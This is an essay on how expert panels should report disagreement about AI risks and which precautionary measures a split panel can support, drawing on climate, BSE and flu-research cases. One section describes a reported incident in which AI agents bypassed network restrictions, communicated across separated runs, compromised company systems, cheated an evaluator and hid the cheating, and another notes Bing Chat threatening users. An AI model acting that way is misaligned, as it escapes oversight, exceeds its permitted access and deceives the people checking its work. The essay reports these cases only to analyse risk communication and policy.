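Governments can remove much of the difficulty by deciding in the mandate how much evidence should lead to action. Experts then only have to say whether the evidence meets that standard. The EU AI Act does this for its scientific panel, which needs only reason to suspect a risk to send an alert. Legislators have already judged that a false alarm is less harmful there than a missed hazard. A government could ask other panels similar questions, such as whether there is at least a 10% chance that current models make novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed at the main laboratory tasks. Based on the novice trial alone, the answer would be yes, and the panel would not have to decide how cautious the country should be.

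A body whose mandate is to assess, such as the UN panel or the Safety Report, should not recommend precaution. Governments agreed to receive its findings on that condition, and if it exceeds its mandate even once, any government that dislikes a later finding will have an excuse to ignore that finding. It can still describe options and calculate the break-even probability for each. If governments also want recommendations, creating a separate body modelled on the UN's 2023–2024 Advisory Body would be safer than widening the panel's mandate, because governments could then reject the advice without attacking the evidence.

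A body with a mandate to advise, such as a committee of the US National Academies, may recommend precaution even when its members disagree about the size of the danger. It should publish its members' interests beforehand and state its finding separately from its advice. It also has to say which costs it considered, who would bear them, which alternatives it rejected and which value judgement led it from the evidence to the measure. For the novice trial, such a committee might write:

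"We think there is about a 40% chance that mid-2025 models make novices at least 1.5 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. We recommend that developers block detailed help with the most dangerous viruses, except for vetted laboratories. Blocking this help will delay some legitimate research, and we considered relying on DNA screening alone. We recommend blocking because we think missing a hazard of this kind would be much worse than the delay. A government that weighs these harms differently can accept our estimate and reject our recommendation."

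## How should a divided panel report its disagreement?

A panel that only assesses evidence still has to decide how to report disagreement among its members. It can negotiate one text that everyone accepts, count votes, print dissents, describe its uncertainty in standard terms, or explain what follows from each side's assumptions. Experts have tried all of these on real hazards, and readers often misunderstood what the experts meant.

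### Consensus text and how it drifts

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mostly chose a single text. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel described its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". The executive summary covers many gaps in the evidence but no dispute between experts. In a disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

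Maria Ressa, the co-chair, made a stronger claim when she presented the report to journalists. According to the United Nations transcript, she called it "the minimum we all agree on". If every member accepts every sentence, the panel doesn't need the disclaimer. Otherwise, her description is wrong, and readers can't tell which sentences are in dispute.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel smoothed over disagreements it had a mandate to record. They want it to publish the level of agreement that counts as consensus and explain how it handles minority positions. Where members disagree, it should print the competing views and the basis for each. The panel had little time (Ressa said its members wrote the report in about a month and a half), but recording a disagreement is often quicker than negotiating a sentence that hides it.

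Consensus drift occurs when a text gradually moves towards wording that nobody will oppose. Suppose a draft reads "current models help beginners write workable plans for growing a virus". A sceptic objects that a plan is not a weapon, so the drafters change "help" to "may help". A worried member then complains that the sentence ignores cyberattacks, and someone suggests "AI may enable malicious use in a range of fields". Each change is small and everyone can accept the result, but the panel has lost a specific finding that experiments support and both camps might have signed.

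The UN panel's summary, for example, warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who puts the probability of such outcomes at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% can both sign that sentence.

Members can also agree on a phrase without noticing that they interpret it differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

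Neutral wording can favour one side too. Eryk Salvaggio, writing for Tech Policy Press, points out that in one passage the UN panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but it defines AI without mentioning the people who make those decisions. He argues that trying to be neutral led the panel into politics, which its mandate was supposed to prevent.

The panel's officials and chairs were also less guarded in their public statements than the report was. In the United Nations press material for the launch, Amandeep Gill, the envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, discussed AI's effect on inequality and called the realities in the report "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", which is a strong claim for a preliminary report.

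Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, gave journalists a better account of one dispute than the summary does, because he explained what each side believes, how he weighs their views and why the difference matters. He said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, while others see a good chance that rapid growth will continue. He knew of no evidence for a plateau but could not rule one out, and he said governments need decisions that hold up in either case.

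### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

A panel can also reach consensus by leaving out what its members cannot agree on. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. Its 2001 range had been 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, so the worst case seemed to have shrunk by a third.

The worst case had not shrunk. Satellites had recently shown glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica speeding up, and ice-sheet models could not reproduce this. The IPCC had no agreed way to estimate the sea-level rise from faster ice flow, so it left that contribution out of the range. It disclosed the exclusion beside the figures, but the upper end of 59 centimetres was easier to remember than the qualification. The IPCC also wrote that a simple extrapolation would add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper end, and that it could not rule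 out more.

Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised this approach in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* later that year. They argued that the drive for consensus tends to exclude the processes that experts understand least, and that the remaining numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds. They thought consensus had been valuable when governments needed to know whether warming was real, but that by 2007 governments needed a fuller picture of the uncertainty, including unlikely but extreme outcomes. They suggested giving more weight to evidence from outside the main models, such as past climates, and asking experts for their individual judgements.

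Later IPCC reports moved in that direction. The 2013 report included faster ice flow in its range of 26 to 82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century, and stated separately that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. The 2021 report gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions, but added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. It gave this second figure low confidence but showed it on the same graph as the likely range. That figure rested partly on a study in which 22 ice-sheet specialists gave estimates, which were combined using Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

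The AI counterpart to the missing ice is the effect of newer models on laboratory work. Researchers found that mid-2025 models improved novices' performance by about 1.4 times, with a wide margin of error, but nobody has measured whether models that make fewer mistakes would get more novices through the whole sequence of tasks. A panel would repeat the mistake of 2007 if it put the 1.4 in its summary and the unmeasured effect in a note. It should print an estimate of that effect next to the measured one, even if the estimate is a wide range from a few specialists.

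People may quote the extreme figure of two metres as a forecast, which could mislead readers who never see the words "low confidence". But even a doubtful upper figure is useful to an engineer designing a flood barrier to last a century, who could not plan for a process that the experts left out.

### The warning that disappeared

A caveat can be lost even when it appears right next to the main finding. After BSE, or mad cow disease, appeared in British cattle in the 1980s, the government asked four scientists under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, none of them specialists in this kind of disease, to assess the danger. In February 1989 they concluded that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health. In the next sentence they warned that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

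They were wrong. In March 1996 ministers announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, most likely from exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported on the affair in 2000. It found that the warning had been overlooked, and that for years people had cited Southwood's report as scientific proof that the risk was remote, when it was a provisional opinion. Ministers and officials believed that the risk was remote and worried about causing a panic, and the inquiry did not find that the government had lied. But their campaign of reassurance was a mistake, and the public felt betrayed when the news came.

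Part of the trouble was that people could quote the reassuring sentence in the Southwood group's conclusion without the warning that depended on it. The group had reasoned that BSE probably came from scrapie, a sheep disease that had not been known to infect people in over 200 years. Suppose it had written: "If BSE behaves like scrapie, the risk to people is remote. We do not know whether it does, and if it does not, the consequences could be extremely serious." A minister could still have quoted only the first sentence, but the quotation would have included the condition.

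The group's advice was also visibly inconsistent. It recommended keeping certain cattle offal out of baby food, without a good explanation of why the same offal was safe for everyone else. Southwood later told a journalist that the group had considered a wider ban unattainable. So its report reflected a guess about what the ministry would accept as well as the evidence on BSE, and readers had no way of knowing that. The government introduced the wider ban itself in November 1989.

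AI panels face the same temptation. "A catastrophe is unlikely but would be very serious" has the same structure as Southwood's conclusion, and a government that wants to do nothing can quote only the first half.

### Votes and minority statements

A vote at least shows that experts disagree. By 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts who advise the government, had to consider whether journals should publish the details.

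In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. When it met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised papers, it unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's.

In the meantime, Fouchier's team had clarified its results, and the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The government had issued a new policy for overseeing such research, and officials had found no practical way to share the missing details only with scientists who needed them. The majority concluded that the benefits of publication now outweighed the danger, while the minority still feared that someone could misuse the findings fairly soon.

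The count showed that a third of the people who had studied the papers and heard confidential briefings still thought one paper was too dangerous to print. Reporting only that the board recommended publication would have hidden this. But the count didn't show how large each member thought the danger was. Two members who both saw a 2% chance of misuse could have voted differently because one valued the benefits for flu surveillance more. A hurried reader might also mistake a vote of 12 to 6 for a two-thirds probability that publication was safe.

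Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who dissented, wrote to the officials who ran it that they had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured the outcome. The letter soon leaked. His complaint may have been unfair, since the board also had new evidence to consider, but a vote count alone would not have alerted readers to a possible problem with how the board reached its decision.

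The dispute continued after the vote. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu viruses more dangerous. Anyone who remembered the six dissenting votes, and not just the recommendation, had less reason to be surprised.

A recorded vote is reasonable for a body that recommends policy, because its members have to accept or reject a measure, but it suits an assessment less well. If members disagree about a probability, the panel should publish each member's estimate, since the estimates contain all the information a vote would provide, plus more detail.

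#### What a dissent should contain

Committees of the US National Academies can print signed dissents. In a 2002 committee report on American fuel-economy rules, most members concluded that making cars lighter and smaller had probably caused an extra 1,300 to 2,600 road deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued in an appendix that the evidence could not support such a figure. The majority kept its estimate, and readers also got a specific criticism that other researchers could test.

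Allowing dissent also affects the main text. If a panel needs everyone's agreement, one member can weaken a sentence by refusing to sign it. If she can publish her objection instead, the majority can keep the stronger wording. The International AI Safety Report's rules allow government nominees to record such objections in a footnote or appendix. The UN panel has published no equivalent rule for its members.

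A useful minority statement identifies the sentence the dissenters reject, offers an alternative, gives the evidence for that alternative and describes what would change their minds. It should also give the number of members who support it, because journalists looking for conflict may otherwise report one dissenter on a panel of forty as an even split.

A panel member who works for an AI company, or whose government dislikes her conclusion, may prefer to dissent anonymously. But readers have good reason to want to know whether a statement that plays down a risk comes from someone whose employer would gain from it. A panel could ask members to sign their statements by default, but allow anonymous ones that disclose the writer's type of employer and any financial interest. In a small panel, these details may still identify her, and she should know this before she writes.

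### Words with fixed meanings

Tucker and colleagues also ask the UN panel for calibrated language, meaning fixed words for fixed degrees of probability or confidence. The IPCC has used it for over two decades. Under its current guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can also estimate a probability, they use a second scale on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

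The first scale suits a divided panel well, because it separates a lack of evidence from a lack of agreement. Applied to AI misuse, it might give these ratings:

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Models score above specialists on written biology tests | Robust | High |
| AI helps beginners write better laboratory plans | Medium | High |
| Mid-2025 models helped beginners complete laboratory work | Limited | Low |
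| Current models make a catastrophic attack likelier | Limited | Low |

The ratings are illustrative, and a real panel would argue about them. But a minister could see at once that the experts agree about the tests and disagree about the attack. An overall confidence level alone would hide some of this. Limited evidence with high agreement and robust evidence with low agreement can both be rated "medium confidence", although the first calls for more research and the second may mean that experts interpret the same studies differently. A divided panel should therefore report its ratings for both evidence and agreement.

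#### How readers misread the scale

The probability words cause more trouble. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 people and asked what probability each conveyed. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended, even when they could look at the official definitions. A later study by Budescu's team, with over 10,000 people in 24 countries, found the same pattern. Many readers will therefore take "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

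Phrases that convey similar probabilities can lead people to different decisions. In experiments by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, most people recommended a medical treatment if there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did if its success was "quite uncertain", even though people gave the two phrases similar probabilities. "Unlikely" draws attention to the reasons why something won't happen, and "a small chance" to the reasons why it might. Southwood's "most unlikely" was therefore probably more reassuring than a number expressing the same probability would have been.

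The IPCC's scale is also poorly suited to catastrophes because it has few terms for small probabilities. The next table shows this using the estimates of the two camps on the imaginary panel of twelve, 0.1% and 10%, and the two pooled figures from earlier. For each figure, it compares the IPCC's main terms with the five levels used in the UK government's 2023 National Risk Register, a public list of the emergencies the government prepares for.

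| Estimate | Narrowest IPCC term that fits | UK register level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptics) | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) | 1 (below 0.2%) |
| 1.04% (geometric mean of the odds) | Very unlikely (0–10%) | 3 (1–5%) |
| 5.05% (average) | Very unlikely (0–10%) | 4 (5–25%) |
| 10% (worried members) | Very unlikely (0–10%) | 4 (5–25%) |

All twelve members could sign "very unlikely", because the range for that term starts at zero and so includes the sceptics' figure too. The panel would then appear unanimous even though its members' estimates differ a hundredfold. The term also covers both sides of the 2% break-even point for the expensive measure in the earlier example, so it would not help a government decide whether to adopt that measure. The British levels each cover roughly a fivefold range at the bottom of the scale, where most catastrophes belong, and they put the two camps three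 levels apart.

Calibrated words therefore work best when the panel gives the number beside them and uses a scale that divides small probabilities finely. The panel still needs to report the split, because it can choose a precise word for an average that none of its members believes.

### Conditional and plural advice

Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy at the University of Sussex, thinks it is a mistake to search for a single answer. In *Keep It Complex* (2010), an article in Nature, he proposed that experts give plural and conditional advice. Plural advice sets out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence, and conditional advice connects each one to the assumptions, values or aims behind it, in the form "if you accept this, then do that". A panel with no mandate to make recommendations can use the same form for its findings, such as "if newer models correct most of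 these mistakes, then the risk is about this high".

Stirling sorts incomplete knowledge into four kinds, based on whether experts know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If they know both, they face risk in the strict sense, and ordinary calculations work. If they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, they face uncertainty. They face ambiguity if they know the probabilities but their main dispute is over how to describe or value the outcomes. If they know neither, they face ignorance.

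AI misuse involves all four categories. Analysts have enough cases of ordinary computer fraud to calculate losses. The probability of a biological attack is uncertain in Stirling's sense. It is ambiguous whether $100 billion in losses belongs in the same category as a million deaths, and an attack of a type nobody has thought of falls under ignorance. A single percentage suits only computer fraud, so a panel that gives one for everything claims knowledge it doesn't have.

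The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, said that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, some consider it likely, and some see it as "a modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because it would be so severe, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Listing these views separately is more honest than blending them into one statement. But the passage doesn't state how many experts hold each view, what probability "modest" means, or which assumptions lead to each view.

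One objection to Stirling's proposal is that governments will pick whichever branch suits them. A minister who wants no new rules will cite the sceptics, and one who wants to restrict foreign models will cite the worried members. A single finding at least makes it harder to claim scientific support for the opposite policy.

Governments already pick what suits them, though, even when a panel gives them a single conclusion. After 1989, British officials reassured the public by quoting only half of one. If the panel publishes its conditions, a minister who relies on the sceptics' branch also has to accept their assumption, for example that better models will not get many more beginners through the laboratory work. A parliamentary committee can ask her why she believes it, and a later trial may show that she was wrong. This gives some protection where parliament and the press are active, but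 much less elsewhere.

Plural advice should also limit which views it includes, because a panel that lists every view will help people who want to delay action. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades insisting that the science was still open. The imaginary panel could require at least two members to support a branch and give evidence for each of its steps. It should print the number of supporters beside each branch, so that a view held by two members doesn't look equal to one held by ten. A member whose view has no other supporters can still write a dissent.

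### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

The UN panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, handled uncertainty better than its July report. The brief concerns loss of control rather than deliberate misuse, but the problem of wording is the same. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs meant to stay separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. Experts disagree widely about what this means for more capable systems.

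*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, according to the panel's web page. It also warns that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. In its press release, the panel says it separated what the incident shows from what might follow, and defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

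This avoids Southwood's mistake. The panel never says that a severe loss of control is unlikely, so nobody can easily quote it as saying that, and its warning does not depend on a reassuring sentence before it. The panel also avoids the mistake of 2007 by discussing the poorly understood part instead of leaving it out.

But in its two main statements, the panel says only that it does not predict disaster and does not promise safety, which is consistent with any probability of disaster from nearly zero to nearly one. The panel could have given its members' estimates, or at least reported that it had asked for them and how widely they differed. Neither the web page nor the press release mentions any disagreement among the members.

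The panel's members evidently had something to disagree about, since the press release offers two explanations of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel calls "more insidious and grave", is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own and lead them to hide what they do. Passages from the brief in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* support both. They describe failures in network isolation, password handling, monitoring and response. According to these passages, greater skill also makes a system with a bad goal more harmful, whereas it usually reduces ordinary mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, but experts differ on how much weight each deserves. By calling the second one "grave", the panel directs readers' concern towards it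 without giving a reason to think it more likely.

#### What the headlines made of it

The panel presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations. But Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service, reported that the panel had called for safeguards to be adapted. That closely resembles a remark by one member, Qinghua Lu, in the press release. Attributing the remark to her was therefore not enough to stop readers from treating her view as the panel's.

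The Chinese technology site IT Home went further and reported that governments should control AI agents before fully understanding the risk. It also reported that the panel described loss of control as the kind of problem the precautionary principle addresses, because the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible while its probability remains unknown. If that is accurate, the panel came close to giving advice, since the principle exists to justify action. The panel's own web summary does not mention the principle.

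On the same day, several members spoke at an event in New York, and AFP's report, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), had almost the opposite emphasis. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, was asked about a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected to a debate in which the danger is either extinction or nothing. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the second.

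These remarks do not contradict the brief. Bengio's distinction is the one the brief uses, and a person can dislike apocalyptic language and still think a catastrophe quite possible. But the two members emphasised different things. In the press release Bengio stressed that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. Barral stressed the harm done by fear, and readers may reasonably consider that she works for a company that builds such systems. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether the two would give similar probabilities of catastrophe.

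The public got a clearer account of this disagreement from an open letter and Yann LeCun's refusal to sign it than from the panel's summary of its own brief. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (October 2026) reported that 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, had signed the letter, which proposed a new oversight body to set containment standards for the whole industry and publish serious safety incidents. LeCun did not sign because he thinks the recent incidents point mainly to engineering errors and not to an existential risk. He was defending the panel's "default interpretation" and rejecting the graver one.

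At the end of September the panel's website listed only the preliminary report and this brief, and no later brief appears to have followed by December 2026. The panel promised to keep earlier versions of the brief online when it revises the text. This is a small but useful safeguard, because anyone can compare the versions and see whether a sentence has become softer or stronger.

### Three ways to word one split

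The imaginary panel now has to write its finding. Its twelve members have agreed to consider an attack in which AI helps the attackers and more than a million people die, within the next five years. A consensus text might read:

> "Advances in AI may enable catastrophic misuse within the next five years, although the likelihood remains uncertain."

This sentence is true, and all twelve members could approve it in ten minutes. But a government would learn from it only that the panel had not dismissed the subject, which the government probably knew already. The sentence also suggests that the members share one uncertain view, when they hold two fairly definite ones.

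With calibrated language, the panel could write:

> "It is very unlikely (at most a 10% chance) that AI will contribute to an attack that kills more than a million people within the next five years. Our confidence in this finding is low."

This is better, because it defines the harm and puts a number beside the words. But it gives no sign that the panel is split. Like Southwood's conclusion, it also puts the reassurance first and the qualification in a separate sentence that people can drop. Adding "low confidence" may not fix this, because one reader will think the true figure could be far above 10% and another will think the panel has nothing worth hearing. Replacing "at most 10%" with one of the averages would be worse, since no member believes either figure.

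The third version states the disagreement first:

> "We disagree about how likely it is that AI will contribute to an attack that kills more than a million people within the next five years. Six of us put the chance at about 1 in 1,000, and six at about 1 in 10. We agree that AI helps beginners plan laboratory work, and that the largest trial of practical skill found no significant benefit from AI but could not exclude a doubling of beginners' success. We disagree mainly about whether newer models, which make fewer mistakes, will enable many more beginners to finish the work, and whether other defences would stop an attacker who finished it. If a repeat of the trial with current models again found no benefit, those of us at 1 in 10 would lower our estimate. If a quarter of the beginners with AI finished, and few of those without it did, those of us at 1 in 1,000 would raise ours."

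The panel should publish this version. It contains findings that both camps accept, so the disagreement does not obscure them. A government can see which assumption it would have to make to side with either camp, and which experiment would test that assumption. If the panel added a pooled figure, readers could see where it came from. The text makes no recommendations, so a body like the UN panel could publish it without exceeding its mandate.

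This method is harder for members because each has to commit to a number, and some scientists will refuse because they think any number would be invented. They could give a range or sign only the agreed findings, and the panel should report how many did so. Estimates will also rarely form two neat groups, and when they don't, a small chart of all the answers is more accurate than a sentence that splits the panel in two. The panel should also check the reasons it gives for the disagreement. When members try to write down what divides them, they may find that they disagree about something else, such as how quickly models will improve, and the panel should then correct its explanation before it publishes.

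The press will shorten the panel's full statement. A newspaper may print "experts see 1 in 10 chance of AI catastrophe", and a company may tell a parliamentary hearing that experts put the risk at 1 in 1,000. The panel can make this selective quotation harder by keeping both figures in one sentence and using that sentence, unchanged, in the summary, the press release and the chair's opening remarks.

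## Which precautionary measures can a divided panel recommend?

Some precautionary measures need much less agreement among panel members than others. Requiring companies to report accidents is useful whether or not a catastrophe is likely, but banning the release of certain models makes sense only to people who think the danger is fairly high. A committee with a mandate to advise can recommend whatever measures all its members accept, while a body that may only assess evidence can list the same measures as options and explain what the case for each one depends on.

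| Measure | Example | What members have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Producing evidence | Companies report serious incidents to a regulator | The present evidence is too thin |
| General defences | Hospitals stockpile protective equipment | The defence is worth having for other reasons too |
| Trigger | A filter becomes compulsory if a trial gives a certain result | Which result should lead to action |
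| Costly restriction | A ban on publishing the most capable models | The danger is large enough to justify the cost |

### Measures that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that thin evidence, though usually used to argue for delay, supports process rules. These govern how developers do things with their systems, whereas substantive rules limit what they may do. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Uncertainty about whether an ingredient is harmful may be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a poor reason to delay labelling, because labels help people learn whether it is.

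The companies that hold most of the evidence have reasons not to share it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on it. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opposing lawyer in court. A company that follows such advice will have few records for a panel to examine. A law requiring those records would make it risky for the company not to keep them.

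Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and the UK and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

The paper was partly a reply to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani asked for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues called the article's milestones too vague to be workable and objected that five of its contributors had not disclosed ties to companies. But the two sides wanted many of the same things.

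Four months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favoured whistleblower protection, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, more public disclosure, and a system for reporting harm after release. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Four other contributors to the 2024 article also worked on the report. It takes no position on any bill and notes that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. Its recommendations therefore illustrate what people can support without settling that dispute.

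Work led by Bommasani and Singer informed the final provisions of SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. It does not forbid the release of any model.

SB 53 still leaves gaps. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or do not specify which figures to report. A law aimed at misuse could have the same weakness. Incident reports describe attempted attacks, but a panel also needs to know how much each new model would help an attacker. Companies will not measure that consistently unless the law specifies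 the test.

#### Why both camps should want the evidence

On the imaginary panel of twelve, the sceptics think the $6 billion measure from the earlier example would lose $5.7 billion, and the worried members think it would gain $24 billion. Suppose the government is equally likely to adopt or reject it. A sceptic who expects a test to prove her right should value that test at up to $2.85 billion, because it would prevent a $5.7 billion mistake that is otherwise 50% likely. By the same reasoning, a worried member should value it at up to $12 billion.

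No real test is that decisive, but a less decisive one can still be worth running. The laboratory trial of 153 novices cost $1.9 million, and even a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the matter would be worth more than that to both camps.

Companies object to the extra paperwork. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of it, and that process rules are far less burdensome than bans. Another worry is that the reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not avoid evidence because it might lead to regulation.

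Incident reports don't give legislators balanced evidence, because they cover only harm. A legislator who reads a hundred of them learns nothing about researchers whose useful work was blocked by a filter. A sceptical panel member could reasonably ask that companies also report those cases, and the worried members would lose nothing by agreeing.

Some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped a beginner grow a virus would also help an attacker. Casper and colleagues therefore propose giving full documents to regulators and redacted ones to the public. Most outside experts would then have to trust the regulator's reading, so a panel should ask that at least some of its members see the full documents.

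### Defences that help under several forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, think governments should prioritize resilience over restriction. They oppose basing AI policy on the precautionary principle. Because they think estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI "is not meaningful" (quoted by Casper and colleagues), their advice cannot depend on such an estimate.

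In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it is a fragile strategy. Many people already know how to build advanced models, and the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Restricting access would also leave the technology with a few companies, whose failures could then affect everyone. They prefer defences that limit the damage from misuse.

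Such defences work no matter where the attacker got help. A DNA supplier that checks its orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a trained colleague. Better ventilation in public buildings slows the spread of both engineered viruses and ordinary flu. So a sceptic can support these measures without changing her estimate of the danger from AI.

In the break-even calculation, the panel subtracts these other benefits from the cost. Suppose the $6 billion measure is a programme of outbreak defences that would also prevent $5.8 billion of harm from natural epidemics. The remaining cost would be $0.2 billion, and the break-even probability would fall from 2% to about 0.07%. That is below the sceptics' 0.1%, so all twelve members could support the programme. The panel would then have to justify the $5.8 billion estimate, but epidemiologists have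 far more data on flu than anyone has on AI-assisted attacks.

Support for this approach has grown among people who also want better safeguards in the models themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the results of a meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They made societal resilience a separate research area, alongside risk assessment, safer design and control, because rising misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Their priorities for biology include worldwide screening of DNA orders. But the contributors agreed only on what to research, so a panel cannot cite the document as support for a screening law.

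#### Could resilience come too late?

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some defences take longer to build than the threats they are meant to stop. Chan and colleagues explain why this is likely in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture, deliver and administer each dose.

AI could speed up both attack and defence in cybersecurity, since a model that finds a flaw can also help to repair it, but repairs may still fall behind. Casper and Mindermann report that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and someone has to write, test and install a repair for each one. A large cloud company can probably do that within days, but a small hospital with old equipment may take months.

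This is a good argument against waiting until an attack is feasible to build defences, but a weaker one for restricting AI instead. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. Limits on commercial models would therefore usually give too little time to build a new vaccine factory. Chan and colleagues conclude that many preparations need to start now. A panel can state how long each defence takes to build, so that governments start with the slowest.

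*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and soon surpassing human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor hold nearly the opposite view of how fast AI will change the world, but in late 2025 they wrote a joint article with the *AI 2027* team to look for common ground. The two groups agreed that companies should face transparency, auditing and reporting requirements, that governments need staff who can follow what the companies are doing, and that a secret, very rapid acceleration of AI would be bad. They also agreed that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, though they still disagreed about whether it would.

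This agreement came from a handful of people who had chosen to cooperate, and it didn't include a slowdown. But their views differed more than the views on most panels will, and they agreed mostly on ways to produce evidence.

### Measures tied to triggers

A trigger is an observable event or test result, agreed in advance, that causes a measure to start, tighten or end. Triggers let people agree on a policy even when they disagree about the future. A sceptic who thinks novices will never make a virus with AI's help can accept a strict rule that applies only if they come close, because she expects it never to take effect. A worried member gets a rule that is ready by the time she expects it to be needed.

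Someone has to choose an indicator to watch, a threshold, a response, and a date or result that ends the response. The following design addresses biological misuse and builds on the trial of 153 novices, in which about 5% of those with AI completed all three core laboratory tasks.

The indicator should be close to the harm and hard to dispute. Written biology tests are quick and cheap but too far from the harm. The panel could instead choose the share of novices who complete all three tasks using the best current models with safety filters switched off. A new trial each year would give 100 novices these models and another 100 only the internet.

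To set the threshold, the panel needs to know how often chance alone would produce a given result. The table shows how often a trial would reach each of two possible thresholds, depending on the share of novices who would finish in the long run.

| True completion rate with AI | At least 10 of 100 finish | At least 15 of 100 finish |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (close to the first trial) | 8% | 0.1% |
| 12% (twice as high) | 77% | 22% |
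| 25% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |

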